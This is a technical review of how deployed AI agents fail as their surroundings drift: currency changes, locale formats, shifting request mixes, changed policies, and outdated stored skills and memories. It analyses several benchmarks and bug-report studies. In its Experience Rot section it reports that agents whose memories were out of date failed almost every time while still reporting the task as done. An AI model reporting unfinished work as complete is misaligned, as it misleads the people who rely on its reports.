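In one Bengali task, the agent found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter and chose an item that exceeded the price limit. Unfamiliar numerals cannot explain the whole pattern, because the Amharic sites used Western numerals and still caused most of the largest drops. The sites kept dates in the unambiguous year-month-day format, so the experiment did not test date order.

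These figures do not directly measure drift, because Monjur and colleagues translated the instructions as well as the websites. When a supplier changes its site's language, the agent's instructions stay the same. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and the commercial ones were low-cost versions. *GTA* (2026) found a similar decline on non-English sites for two other web agents.

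Many multilingual tests change the language but not the local conventions. *BabelArena* (2026) lists two earlier benchmarks that mainly translate the task inputs. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test of customer-service agents, also replaces names, addresses and phone numbers, but some tasks became impossible during the adaptation and had to be repaired. *WorldBench* (2026) writes its tasks separately for each of seven languages, with local dates and currencies. Isolating the effect of a decimal comma requires running the same task before and after the change of format, so comparing a German task with a different English one is not enough.

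### Defenses and their gaps

The most direct defense is to include the unit in the data. A schema can require a currency code with every amount, or use a field name such as `amount_eur_cents`. The harness can then reject an amount without a currency, which turns a silent change into an error. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tests agents on a temperature setting with no stated unit and treats a sensible guess as the right response. Guessing is risky for a payment, though it may be reasonable for a thermostat.

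Labels fail if they are wrong or if the agent ignores them. In one *AgentCheck* test, agents were asked for India's current population, and the tool returned a figure from 2011 with the year attached. Three of the five agents still presented it as current. Conversions can also go wrong when two components both handle them. In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026), a model read values from physics charts and another program converted them. Sometimes both took a square root and sometimes neither did, which caused errors of about eight orders of magnitude. The solution was for the model to return the original values with a label and for the program to do every conversion.

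The same project used a range check to catch wrong labels. This worked because squared and unsquared values lay far apart, but lev and euro amounts overlap. Suppose the Bulgarian supplier's invoices are spread evenly between €2,000 and €12,000, and the harness rejects anything outside that range. If the agent reads lev as euros, the check catches the error only for invoices above €6,136, or 59% of them. If the agent converts euros as if they were lev, the check catches the error only for invoices below €3,912, or 19% of them. Both wrong payments in the example above would pass. When an error multiplies or divides every value by the same factor, a range check is certain to catch it only if that factor is larger than the ratio of the highest valid value to the lowest, which here is 6. The check would therefore always catch a mix-up between euros and cents, which differ by a factor of 100.

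A cross-check compares the value with a second source, such as a purchase order. It can catch a twofold error that a range check misses, but only if the second source does not share the error. At a stop in Ottawa, the crew of the Air Canada plane had the fuel measured again, then used the same wrong factor to convert it. Calling the same API twice has a similar weakness, because a supplier's API that has changed currency will return the same number again. In *RITE*, agents that noticed an error succeeded in 65.5% of cases when they called the original tool again and 38.7% when they did not, but the benchmark guaranteed that a recorded call would return the correct value. Even an independent source may show only that two amounts disagree, so the harness should hold the payment until a person determines which is right.

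## Seasonal data and changing requests

An agent can get worse even if every API, website and clock behaves as it did during testing. Its users may start asking for different things, or the correct response to the same request may change, and neither change produces an error message. An accounting firm gets harder questions before a tax deadline, a shop gets more returns after Christmas, and a university gets more enrollment problems at the start of term. Tax rates, prices and refund policies also change, sometimes in the same weeks.

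### The arithmetic of mix shift

Suppose an agent handles several types of request. If p_k is the share of requests that belong to type k, and s_k is the agent's success rate on that type, its overall success rate is

S = Σ p_k s_k.

The table gives invented figures for an accounting firm's agent.

| Request | Success rate | Share in June | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of a tax return | 95% | 80% | 40% |
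| Deadline extension | 80% | 15% | 35% |
| Correction to a filed return | 60% | 5% | 25% |

In June the agent succeeds on 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 60% = 91% of requests. The same calculation gives 81% for April, although the agent's success rate on each type of request is the same in both months. If the firm receives 1,000 requests in June and 3,000 in April, the agent fails on 90 requests in June and 570 in April.

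Concept drift lowers the agent's success rate on a given type of request. Suppose the mix is the same as in June, but the tax authority changes the rules for extensions and the agent keeps applying the old ones, so its success rate on extensions drops from 80% to 20%. The overall rate is then 82%, almost the same as in the April example. New instructions would fix this problem, but in April no instruction was out of date, so the firm would have to improve the agent's handling of corrections or pass them to staff.

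Both changes can happen together. With a prime for the new values, the change in the overall rate is

S′ − S = Σ (p′_k − p_k) s_k + Σ p′_k (s′_k − s_k),

where the left-hand sum is the effect of the mix and the right-hand sum is the effect of the changed success rates. If the new extension rule arrives in April, the mix costs 10 points and the rule costs 0.35 × 60 = 21 points, which leaves the agent at 60%. The same rule change costs only 9 points in June.

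This calculation has two practical limits. First, a test set drawn from June's requests contains few of the types that matter in April. A sample of 200 would include about ten corrections, and an agent with a true success rate of 60% on corrections could easily score anywhere from 30% to 90% on those ten. Second, the split depends on how finely the firm divides its requests. If April's corrections involve more complicated returns, the success rate on corrections falls even if no rule has changed. To identify concept drift, the firm has to check whether the correct answers to old requests are still correct.

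Wibowo and colleagues similarly distinguish, in reinforcement learning, between changes in the situations where tasks begin and changes in what earns a reward. In the benchmarks and experiments they examined, the ranking of methods depended on which of the two changed, and no method was best under every change. An agent may therefore fail when the returns policy changes, even if it handles a holiday rush well.

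### When the correct answer changes

Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. A customer who asks for a refund on a kettle bought 20 days ago should now be refused, although the same request would have been approved before the change. An agent still using the 30-day rule will get this wrong even though it has the correct date, whereas an agent with a calendar bug applies the correct rule to the wrong date.

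Whether the agent fails depends on where it gets the rule. If it fetches the policy page for each request, it gets the new period. If a developer copied the 30 days into its instructions, it will keep approving refunds under the old rule until somebody edits the instructions. An agent's memory can become outdated in the same way when a user's preferences change. Fetching the rule is not always enough, because the model also has to apply it. In the ticket-price experiment by Lv and colleagues, one fine-tuned model often failed to do so.

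### Revising instructions while the mix changes

Developers can respond to changing requests by revising the agent's instructions after recent failures. But those failures come mostly from whatever users are asking about at the time, so a revision may help with those requests and harm others. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift*, tested ways of revising instructions under these conditions. They used the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the customer.

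They took 486 tasks, set 66 aside for testing and divided the rest into ten batches of 42. The agent worked through one batch at a time, and a language model revised its instructions after each batch based on the failed conversations. The mix of user intents alternated every two batches:

| Tasks | Picture messages | Mobile data | Phone service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 30 | 9 | 3 |
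| Batches 3, 4, 7 and 8 | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| Held-out test | 30 | 30 | 6 |

Hsu and Lu compared three methods of revising an agent's instructions. The first edits them as ordinary text in a single step, with a request to avoid conflicts. The second, their own method GRACE, breaks the instructions into small units, such as rules and facts, and links related units in a graph. After each edit, it compares the units near the change, merges duplicates and repairs contradictions, then writes the result back to the text the agent reads. The third uses the graph but skips the comparison.

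The agent attempted each held-out task three times. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which all three attempts succeeded, averaged over five runs of the whole experiment.

| Method | Start | After 6 batches | After 8 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 9.1 | 21.5 | 23.6 | 19.1 |
| Graph without comparison | 9.1 | 45.8 | 30.3 | 24.8 |
| GRACE | 9.1 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 66.1 |

Only GRACE kept improving, while the graph without comparison lost nearly half its score between the sixth and tenth batches. With GRACE, the agent solved 97.9% of tasks at least once in three attempts, so most of its remaining failures were on tasks it had solved in another attempt.

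The text method's instructions grew from about 23,000 characters to 83,000, compared with 51,000 for GRACE. In a single run of each method, a language model judge found more contradictions in the text method's instructions than in those of either graph version. In the same runs, the text method's score on mobile-data tasks dropped by 50 points as the mix first changed and then changed back, and it never recovered, while GRACE's score dropped by 23 points and recovered.

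The held-out tasks always had the same mix, so these results reflect what the revisions did to the instructions rather than a change in the mix being tested. But all three methods were run on the alternating batches, and without a comparison run on a constant mix, we can't tell how much of the harm came from the shift and how much from ten rounds of editing. GRACE also used about six model calls per revision while the text method used one, so some of GRACE's advantage may come from the extra computation. The experiment covered only one domain and one agent model, which is now old.

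### How older predictive models lost accuracy

Companies and hospitals used small models to predict quantities such as sales or the risk of readmission long before language-model agents existed. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how such models age. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs, they ran 20,000 simulations, each time training the model on one year of data and testing it after a random delay. Accuracy degraded over time in 91% of the pairs.

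Models that predicted flight delays and hospital waits less than an hour ahead had errors that rose and fell in a 365-day cycle, although the original data showed no obvious yearly cycle. On weather data, a neural network trained on three months of data had errors with a stronger yearly cycle and higher peaks than one trained on a full year.

A fixed model's expected error is an average over the inputs it receives and their correct answers, so it can change only if the inputs or answers change. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that drift in the data cannot fully explain this aging. They reason partly from the fact that one model could fail where another stayed accurate on the same data. Their results fit a simpler explanation, that some models are much more sensitive than others to small drifts. The 91% figure is the share of pairs that degraded, regardless of the size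 of the loss.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, built a benchmark from timestamped data. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on new examples from the same years and from later ones. The table shows percent accuracy for standard training, except in the row for deaths, which uses a ranking score where random guessing gets 50.

| Task | Same years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
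| Gender in school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 |

The paper's summary gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. None of the 13 training methods that Yao and colleagues compared was consistently better than standard training.

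These numbers do not show how much accuracy a typical model loses, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy fell. They left out a rainfall dataset, the one with a clear seasonal pattern, because models trained on data from October to April did almost as well on the following summer as models trained on a mixture of months (46.1% against 47.6%). They also did not separate changes in the inputs from changes in the correct answers.

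Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, also object that later data may be harder to classify. In the yearbook photos, for example, the features that separate the two classes overlap more in later decades. They propose dividing the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the later period. Suppose a model scores 90% on its own period and 70% on a later one, where a newly trained model scores 75%. The drop is 20 points, but retraining would recover only five. On the satellite images, a regularly updated model kept at least 60% of the newly trained model's accuracy for about five years after its last update. This threshold is lenient, since a model scoring 30% would meet it if a new model scored 50%.

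The best-known sudden change came in early 2020, when lockdowns altered what people bought and how they paid within weeks. Sales from earlier springs did not predict demand for flour or office clothes. A customer's sudden switch to buying everything online might have suggested card theft in 2019 but was ordinary in April 2020, which is concept drift for a fraud model. Accounts of these failures are mostly anecdotal, but the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) summarizes a hospital simulation in which retrained models predicted sepsis better than unchanged ones under shifts like those of the pandemic. The review also describes a study in which repeated retraining increased false alarms while a standard accuracy measure looked stable. In that study, retraining on the full history worked better than updating on recent data alone.

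### What carries over to agents

The arithmetic of mix shift applies to any system that handles several types of request, whatever kind of model it uses. The seasonal errors are relevant to testing agents, because a test set collected in one quarter may contain almost nothing from the busiest part of the year. The hospital study and the experiment by Hsu and Lu both found that repeated updates can do harm.

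The percentages do not carry over to agents. A small predictive model learns the link between inputs and answers only from its training data, so a new rule makes it wrong until somebody retrains it. An agent can read the new rule if its tools or instructions contain it. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) summarizes earlier studies in which language models lost accuracy on text written long after their training data, but those studies tested much older models on tasks such as finding names in text.

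A fall in an agent's success rate can go unnoticed for much longer than a fall in a forecasting model's accuracy. A shop learns the following week whether its sales forecast was right, but nobody may ever check whether an agent was right to refuse a refund.

### The claim that ChatGPT gave shorter answers in December

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving brief answers and telling them to do the work themselves. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, called the change unintentional and said it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people work less in December, and that the date in its prompt made it do the same.

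Rob Lynch tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, and Willison quotes the result. Lynch sent the same programming task with a system prompt that gave the month as either May or December, and collected 477 answers for each month. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. In a t-test, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was below 0.00000023.

Attempts to repeat the test gave conflicting results. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reported that others had reproduced the result. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Ian Arawjo objected that answer lengths do not follow the normal distribution that a t-test assumes, and he found no difference with a more suitable test. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes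 an attempt with 80 answers per month, which gave a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

That smaller test is weak evidence against the claim. Lynch's figures imply that answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. With 80 answers per month, a test at the usual significance cutoff would detect a real difference of 212 characters only slightly more than half the time. The objection about the normal distribution also matters less than it seems, because a t-test is usually reliable with samples as large as Lynch's, even when the data aren't normally distributed.

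A more serious problem is that Lynch compared only two months on one task, with no negative control, such as May against June, to show how much answers vary between dates not associated with holidays. Later experiments suggest that they vary a good deal. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, ran six open models on four benchmarks and changed only the date in the system prompt. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of questions switched between right and wrong, although average accuracy moved by only about two points. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Answer length changed by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model, but longer and shorter answers can cancel out over many questions. A significant difference between May and December is therefore weak evidence of an effect specific to December.

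In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with every date in 2024. On multiple-choice questions, a model's accuracy differed by up to 6 points between its best and worst dates but showed no consistent trend over the year (the median correlation with the date was 0.02). Dates that helped one model were no more likely than chance to help another. They also tested GPT-5.1 on the real dates of 3 to 9 December 2025, and its scores varied by up to 4 points. These tests measured accuracy rather than length, and a correlation over the year could miss a small dip confined to December, but the results don't support the idea that models in general do worse in winter.

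The original complaints may have had a different cause. They began in November, around the time of OpenAI's last update, and the date in the prompt cannot explain why answers got shorter before December. OpenAI later changed the model's behavior, and its chief executive announced in February 2024 that ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). A provider can also change what it serves without telling users. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Anthropic's Sonnet 5 every day. The chatbot's comments averaged 82.5 characters on days when it reported a knowledge cutoff in August, and 71.0 on days when it reported January. That difference in length is about three times as large as the one Lynch found. The paper infers that a different model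 or configuration was running under the same name.

Developers can tell these explanations apart by sending the same prompts every day with the date held fixed. If the answers still get shorter, the date is not the cause.

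## Stored skills and memories that go out of date

An agent handles change best when it reads the current page, schema or rule before acting. An agent with a memory has a reason to skip that step, because repeating a payment call that worked last month takes less work than looking it up and usually gives the right result. But if the bank has changed its API since then, repeating the old call can make the agent fail at a task it could have done without the memory.

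Agents store procedures, notes on how to call tools, and facts about their users. This text stays the same when the things it describes change, and the harness usually retrieves it by how well it matches the current request. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing such memories, points out that an outdated memory can remain highly relevant. For example, the invoice agent's note on paying its supplier matches a request to pay that supplier equally well before and after a redesign. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the reuse of a once-correct procedure "skill shadowing" and notes that skill libraries don't retest procedures before calling them.

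An agent can also keep following a stored warning about an API fault after the provider has fixed it, because the agent avoids the call that would reveal the fix. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives a related example, in which an agent wrongly concludes that an API always fails with a certain parameter. The agent then avoids that call, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the belief.

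### A tool change after the agent has learned the old tool

Qian, Yu and colleagues described this case as untested in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (July 2026). They imagine two users of a reporting assistant whose statistics service starts to require an extra argument. The light user's assistant has no stored skills, so it may recover after one failed call. The power user's assistant has a note about the old call and a report-writing skill built on it, so the same change may break several kinds of report. Their only figures for this example come from a simulation in which they set how often each assistant repairs a call.

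Xu, Yin and colleagues (November 2026) tested the central part of this case in *Experience Rot*. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, the calendar's guest list is called `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. An agent first completed a task on one version, then got a similar task on either the same version or the other one. In a third condition, the agent got only the second task. The services accepted outdated calls without an error and ignored the parts they did not recognize.

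The table shows how often six models completed the final task. The ranges cover different kinds of change and different ways the agent could learn about them.

| Documentation | No experience | Experience of the current version | Experience of the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives a value's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |

With complete documentation, the agents nearly always completed the task without a memory, but outdated experience at least halved their success rate. The 49% comes from runs where the tool definition in the prompt already listed the new field. In one of these, the definition listed `guests`, but the agent wrote `attendees`, and the calendar stored an event with no participants. A harness that fetches the current schema therefore protects an agent less if the agent remembers the old one.

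The agents failed because they stopped checking the documentation. Agents without experience searched it in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, while agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not the experience was current. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported that it had done the task.

The same failure appeared when the experience was in a memory file, a retrieved note or a skill instead of the conversation, and it grew with the number of earlier tasks. Announcing the update barely helped. Checking the stored result after each write helped but more than doubled the number of model calls.

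Some earlier studies gave agents a history written by the researchers. Xu, Yin and colleagues found that a single checking step in such a history removed most of the harm, because the agents copied the check along with the call. Developers might get the same benefit by writing a check into each saved procedure.

None of the six models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. A service that rejects unknown fields would have turned some of these silent failures into errors, but real services often don't reject such fields. Xu, Yin and colleagues cite a test in which four of five production endpoints ignored an undeclared parameter. The experiment also leaves open whether one stale memory spreads errors to a user's other tasks, which is the other half of the question that Qian and colleagues raised.

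### Outdated facts about users

A fact about a user can become false without anyone saying so. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user says that they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. An assistant should then stop suggesting bike routes, although the user never withdrew the earlier statement. The researchers had a language model generate 400 such scenarios, which human experts reviewed and edited. They hid the two statements from each scenario in long conversation histories and asked about each scenario in three ways.

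The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced, gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Question | New statement concerns the same fact | New statement affects the old fact indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92 | 69 |
| Makes a request that assumes the old fact | 30 | 14 |
| Makes a request that depends on the current fact | 71 | 55 |

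When asked directly, the model usually identified the fact as out of date, but it often followed requests that assumed it was still true. Users are much more likely to make such requests than to ask whether a memory is still valid.

Better retrieval would not solve this. LightMem, the strongest existing memory system in the test, retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the requests that assumed the old fact. The answer was still wrong in 99% of those cases. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the old entry too, but classified only 3.3% of such entries as needing an update.

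Chao and colleagues built a prototype that makes this judgment as soon as new information arrives and marks old entries as stale. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%. On requests that depended on the current fact without mentioning it, it still answered only 32% and 43% correctly.

### Finding outdated skills with DriftBench and SkillGuard

A monitor can also look for outdated skills before an agent uses them. Fan and colleagues built a monitor called SkillGuard and a benchmark to test it called DriftBench. DriftBench contains 880 pairs of a skill and a change, and only some of the changes make the skill outdated.

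| Kind of pair | Number | Source or example |
|---|---|---|
| Generated drift | 174 | Changes that a language model proposed for 49 skills, checked by a second model and the researchers |
| Real drift | 107 | Changes recorded in software registries and changelogs |
| No change | 49 | The same skill twice |
| Formatting change | 300 | Sections in a new order |
| Harmless change of value | 250 | A new version number in a comment |

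The last three rows are the 599 negative controls. In a random sample of 176 pairs, human auditors corrected details in 14 but found no wrong drift labels.

SkillGuard turns a skill into a list of contract records. Each record has the form

c = (t, r, v, e),

where t is the type of assumption, r is its role, v is the value to check and e is the passage that contains it. The role is either operational, meaning that the procedure relies on the value, or incidental. Two records for the invoice agent might look like this:

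| Type | Role | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| API path | Operational | `/v2/payments` | "Send each payment to /v2/payments" |
| Version | Incidental | 2.3 | "Last tested with version 2.3 of the bank's library" |

Ordinary code finds obvious candidates, such as web addresses and version numbers, and a language model then adds assumptions stated in prose and assigns the roles. SkillGuard reports a violation only if a record is operational, the change is of a compatible type, and the old value matches the value in the record. The first record therefore fails if the bank moves its payments to `/v3/payments`, but SkillGuard ignores the change if the library reaches version 2.4.

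The table compares SkillGuard, using the best of five language models, with other methods.

| Method | Drifts detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing old and new text | 30% | 0% |
| Probing every value, without contracts | 30% | 40% |
| Scanning dependencies for new versions | 11% | 10% |
| Extracting contracts in a single model pass | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard | 76% | 0% |
| Running the skill in a complete environment | 100% | 0% |

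SkillGuard raised no false alarm on any of the 599 controls, so its true rate on similar cases is probably below 0.6%. Its detection rate is less certain. With the weakest model it was 24%, and a breakdown by type shows that the 76% corresponds to 32 of 42 drifts:

| Type of drift | Cases | Detected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Version bump | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| API migration | 6 | 5 | 5 |
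| Dependency update | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Configuration | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Deprecation | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Authentication | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Schema | 5 | 3 | 2 |

SkillGuard did best when the repair only required replacing one value with another. It repaired none of the three cases with a new login method, which usually requires different steps.

Fan and colleagues also tested what a model needs to know to repair a skill. When told only that the skill was stale, the model succeeded in 2 of 20 cases (10%). When given the violated contract, it succeeded in 25 of 32 (78%) in a single round. SkillGuard had detected those 32 out of 42 drifts, so detection and repair together fixed 25 of 42 (60%). When given a plain description of the change without a contract record, the model succeeded in 12 of 20 cases, which is not significantly worse than with the contract. Most of the improvement may therefore come from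 telling the model what changed, in whatever form.

The repair counts as successful if the new value appears in the skill and the old value does not. This check does not run the skill. Suppose the bank's new API expects cents where the old one expected euros. A repair that updates the address but not the amounts would pass the check, and the agent would pay one hundredth of each bill. The check also rejects some valid repairs that use equivalent wording.

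In a test on current conditions, SkillGuard scanned 49 real skills without a list of known changes. Twenty-two of the skills had at least one confirmed drift. SkillGuard flagged 12 of these and missed the other ten. It also flagged two more skills, which the researchers later judged to be outdated as well. A company that relied on it would rarely investigate a false alarm but would keep using many outdated skills.

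### Updating a skill after a software release

A single release can make many parts of a skill wrong. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 releases from 57 software projects and gave agents a set of skills for the old version and the full official record of code changes. The median set had 92 outdated lines. The agents had to remove or revise those lines and leave the rest alone.

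The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69.7% on a measure that combines the share of outdated lines a model changed with the share of its changes that were needed. The worst scored 29.9%. GPT-5.4 changed the most outdated lines, about 75%, but edited nearly three times as many lines as necessary. MiniMax-M2.5 changed only 23% of the outdated lines. Telling the models which files were affected raised the average score on the 20 hardest releases from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right files was only part of the problem.

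All six models have newer versions. The score measures edits, not whether the updated skills work. The researchers also chose releases known to make skills stale, so the study does not show how often releases have this effect.

### EvoArena and EvoMem

An agent in long service meets a series of changes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, built three sets of tasks in which the surroundings change from one version to the next:

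- Workflows on a computer's command line, with 89 tasks in up to five versions each. In one, the agent must always publish the same web page, but the deployment method, folder, permissions and branch rules change.
- Software repositories, with 50 sequences of 5 to 15 real updates. Each new task starts from the code as it stood after the previous update.
- User preferences, with 505 multiple-choice questions about ten long conversations. For example, a user might enjoy hard hikes, avoid them after an injury and later return to easy trails.

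They also proposed EvoMem, an addition to an agent's existing memory. Whenever the agent revises an entry, EvoMem saves a patch with the old text, the new text, the reason and the evidence. The agent normally works from the latest memory but can retrieve patches relevant to its task.

The table gives average percentage scores over eight models. For workflows and preferences, the sequence score is the share of sequences with no mistakes. For repositories, it is the share of each sequence completed before the first failure.

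| Tasks | Single task | With EvoMem | Sequence | With EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflows | 43.6 | 46.0 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Repositories | 27.9 | 28.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Preferences | 47.3 | 49.0 | 40.0 | 43.2 |

These scores do not measure how much the changes lowered performance, because some tasks would be hard even if nothing had changed. The workflow figures suggest that task difficulty matters a good deal. If success on each version were independent, an agent with a 43.6% success rate would complete five in a row 1.6% of the time. The actual figure was 21.5%, which means that agents tended to solve either most versions of a task or few of them.

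EvoMem raised scores on single tasks by an average of 1.5 points, but some models did worse with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2.4 points and Kimi K2.6 lost 2.6 on repository tasks, and GLM-5.1 lost 2.9 on preference tasks. EvoMem helped most clearly on tasks that depend on history. It added 5.2 points on questions about how a preference had developed. In repository tests of three models, agents broke something that had previously worked in 6.3% of tasks with EvoMem, compared with 9.1% without it.

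Memory can also lose its value as changes accumulate. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark of data analysis over successive periods, carrying memory forward helped Qwen-3.5-397B, but it helped Gemma-4-31B only at first and worsened that model's performance in later periods.

### What each remedy costs and misses

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Relearning records that were still correct | Changes before the date |
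| Version tag | Cooperation from the service's owner | Changes without a new version number |
| Recheck before use | Extra calls and time | Changes that the check cannot observe |
| Deletion | Relearning everything, and loss of history | Copies and summaries of the deleted record |

Expiry dates are simple, but they take no account of whether anything has changed. Suppose a dependency changes at random at an average rate λ, and an agent uses a stored record evenly until it expires after time T. The share of uses that rely on an outdated record is

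1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

If what a record describes changes once a year on average and records expire after three months, 11.5% of uses rely on an outdated record. Making records expire after one month lowers this to 4%, but 92% of them are still correct when they expire.

Version tags let agents keep a stored record until its source changes. Wu and Canedo (2026), in *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, had a server attach a version to each suggested fix for a failed request, so that agents could store the fix and discard it when the version changed. The tags made responses 15% larger. When agents discarded every fix that depended on a changed table, they lost correct ones too, and five of the seven models never succeeded on their first attempt after the change. Discarding only the fixes for changed rows avoided this, and four of the models then used 29–33% fewer tokens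 than they did without memory.

A valid record helps only if the model follows it. Given identical fixes, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied all of them on the first try. Claude Sonnet 5 applied at most 11%, because it would not add fields that were missing from the original request. The tags worked without error partly because the test server always updated them. If a supplier changed its currency without changing its version number, the agent's record would still look valid.

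Skills can be rechecked without the service owner's help. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a shared marketplace of skills that calls read-only endpoints every six hours and flags removed fields or changed types. It cannot safely test a payment this way, and it would miss an amount's switch from lev to euros because the type stays the same. Reading back the result, which worked for Xu, Yin and colleagues, would reveal a wrong payment only after the money had been sent, so the invoice agent would have to check the currency of each invoice before paying it. Jiang and colleagues found that current systems largely lack proactive drift detection.

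Deleting an agent's memory removes anything outdated, but the agent may then use more tokens and succeed less often. In a small trial with ten software projects, *Repo2Skill-Evo* found that an agent with a skill did about as well as one that read the source code, but used an average of 52,000 tokens instead of 273,000. In the *Experience Rot* tests with incomplete documentation, agents succeeded 100% of the time with current experience, 63% with none and 23% with outdated experience. At those rates, deleting a memory raises the average success rate only if the memory is more than 48% likely to be outdated. With complete documentation, the threshold is below 25%.

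Deleting one entry may not remove its effects. *PLACEMEM* (2026), a design for agent memory, gives the example of a support agent that stores an outdated refund policy. Correcting the stored sentence leaves unchanged any summaries and caches that the system made from it. The alternative is to keep the old entry and mark it as invalid, which works only if the software acts on the mark when it reads the entry. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) proposes a guard that checks each record when the software reads it and withholds those it can identify as revoked.

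Keeping an old entry is useful when the old rule still applies to some cases. After Bulgaria adopted the euro, the invoice agent needed the new currency for January's invoices and the old one for December's. If it had deleted everything it knew about the lev, it would have had to work out the conversion again to pay the December invoices.

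## What incident records show about how often drift causes failures

No published record shows how often drift makes deployed agents fail. The nearest figure comes from bug reports in agent software projects, where about 38% of faults have causes that resemble drift, although some of these turn out not to be drift. The experiments on APIs, websites and memories cannot measure how often drift causes failures, because in most of them the researchers made the changes themselves.

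An incident record is a written account of a failure, such as a bug report, a postmortem or a database entry. Incident records can show what share of the recorded failures drift caused, but calculating the rate of such failures also requires the number of times the agents ran. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 times and fail ten times, four of them because of drift. Drift then accounts for 40% of failures and causes a failure in 0.4% of runs. If the developers prevent three of the other six failures, drift's share rises to four out of seven, or 57%, while its rate stays at 0.4%.

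### Bug reports from agent projects

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied 40 open-source projects, most of them frameworks and libraries that developers use to build agents. They collected closed bug reports and accepted code changes, using keyword filters and GPT-4.1 to remove unrelated items, which left 13,602. They drew a random sample of 385 that matched the mix of project types and read each item to identify the fault, its symptom and its root cause.

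The root causes in their table add up to 361. Four of the 12 categories resemble drift:

| Root cause | Faults | Share of 361 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency drift | 79 | 21.9% | crewAI could not be installed on Windows |
| Unstable model interfaces | 42 | 11.6% | AutoGen's requests failed after an update to OpenAI's client library |
| Unstable external APIs | 12 | 3.3% | Langflow could not connect to OpenAI |
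| Outdated documentation | 5 | 1.4% | Old instructions led crewAI users to configure it wrongly |
| Total | 138 | 38.2% | |

The total would be 36% of all 385 faults. Sampling error could move this figure by about five points either way, but the category definitions matter more.

Of the four examples, the AutoGen fault is the clearest case of drift. The update removed support for a parameter called `request_timeout`, so requests that had worked began to fail. The crewAI installation failed because crewAI needed a library called uvloop, which does not run on Windows. This incompatibility did not require any change outside the project. Shah and colleagues describe the Langflow fault as a mistake in how Langflow handled a web address.

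Many of the 79 dependency faults also appeared before any agent was running, 26 as failed installations and 18 as failed builds (a build turns source code into a program ready to run). Operators can get the same errors when they reinstall a working agent on a new server, but an agent that is already running usually doesn't encounter them. Without these 44 faults, the total falls to 94, or 26% of the 361 causes.

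Some drift may, however, be counted in other categories. The largest of these, mismatched data formats, has 101 faults. Shah and colleagues attribute them to developers of separate components making different assumptions about the data, but a tool that changes its response format would produce the same symptom. They also link some login failures to code that mishandles expired credentials, which is a date problem too. The 38% figure is therefore a rough upper estimate for these projects, not a strict limit.

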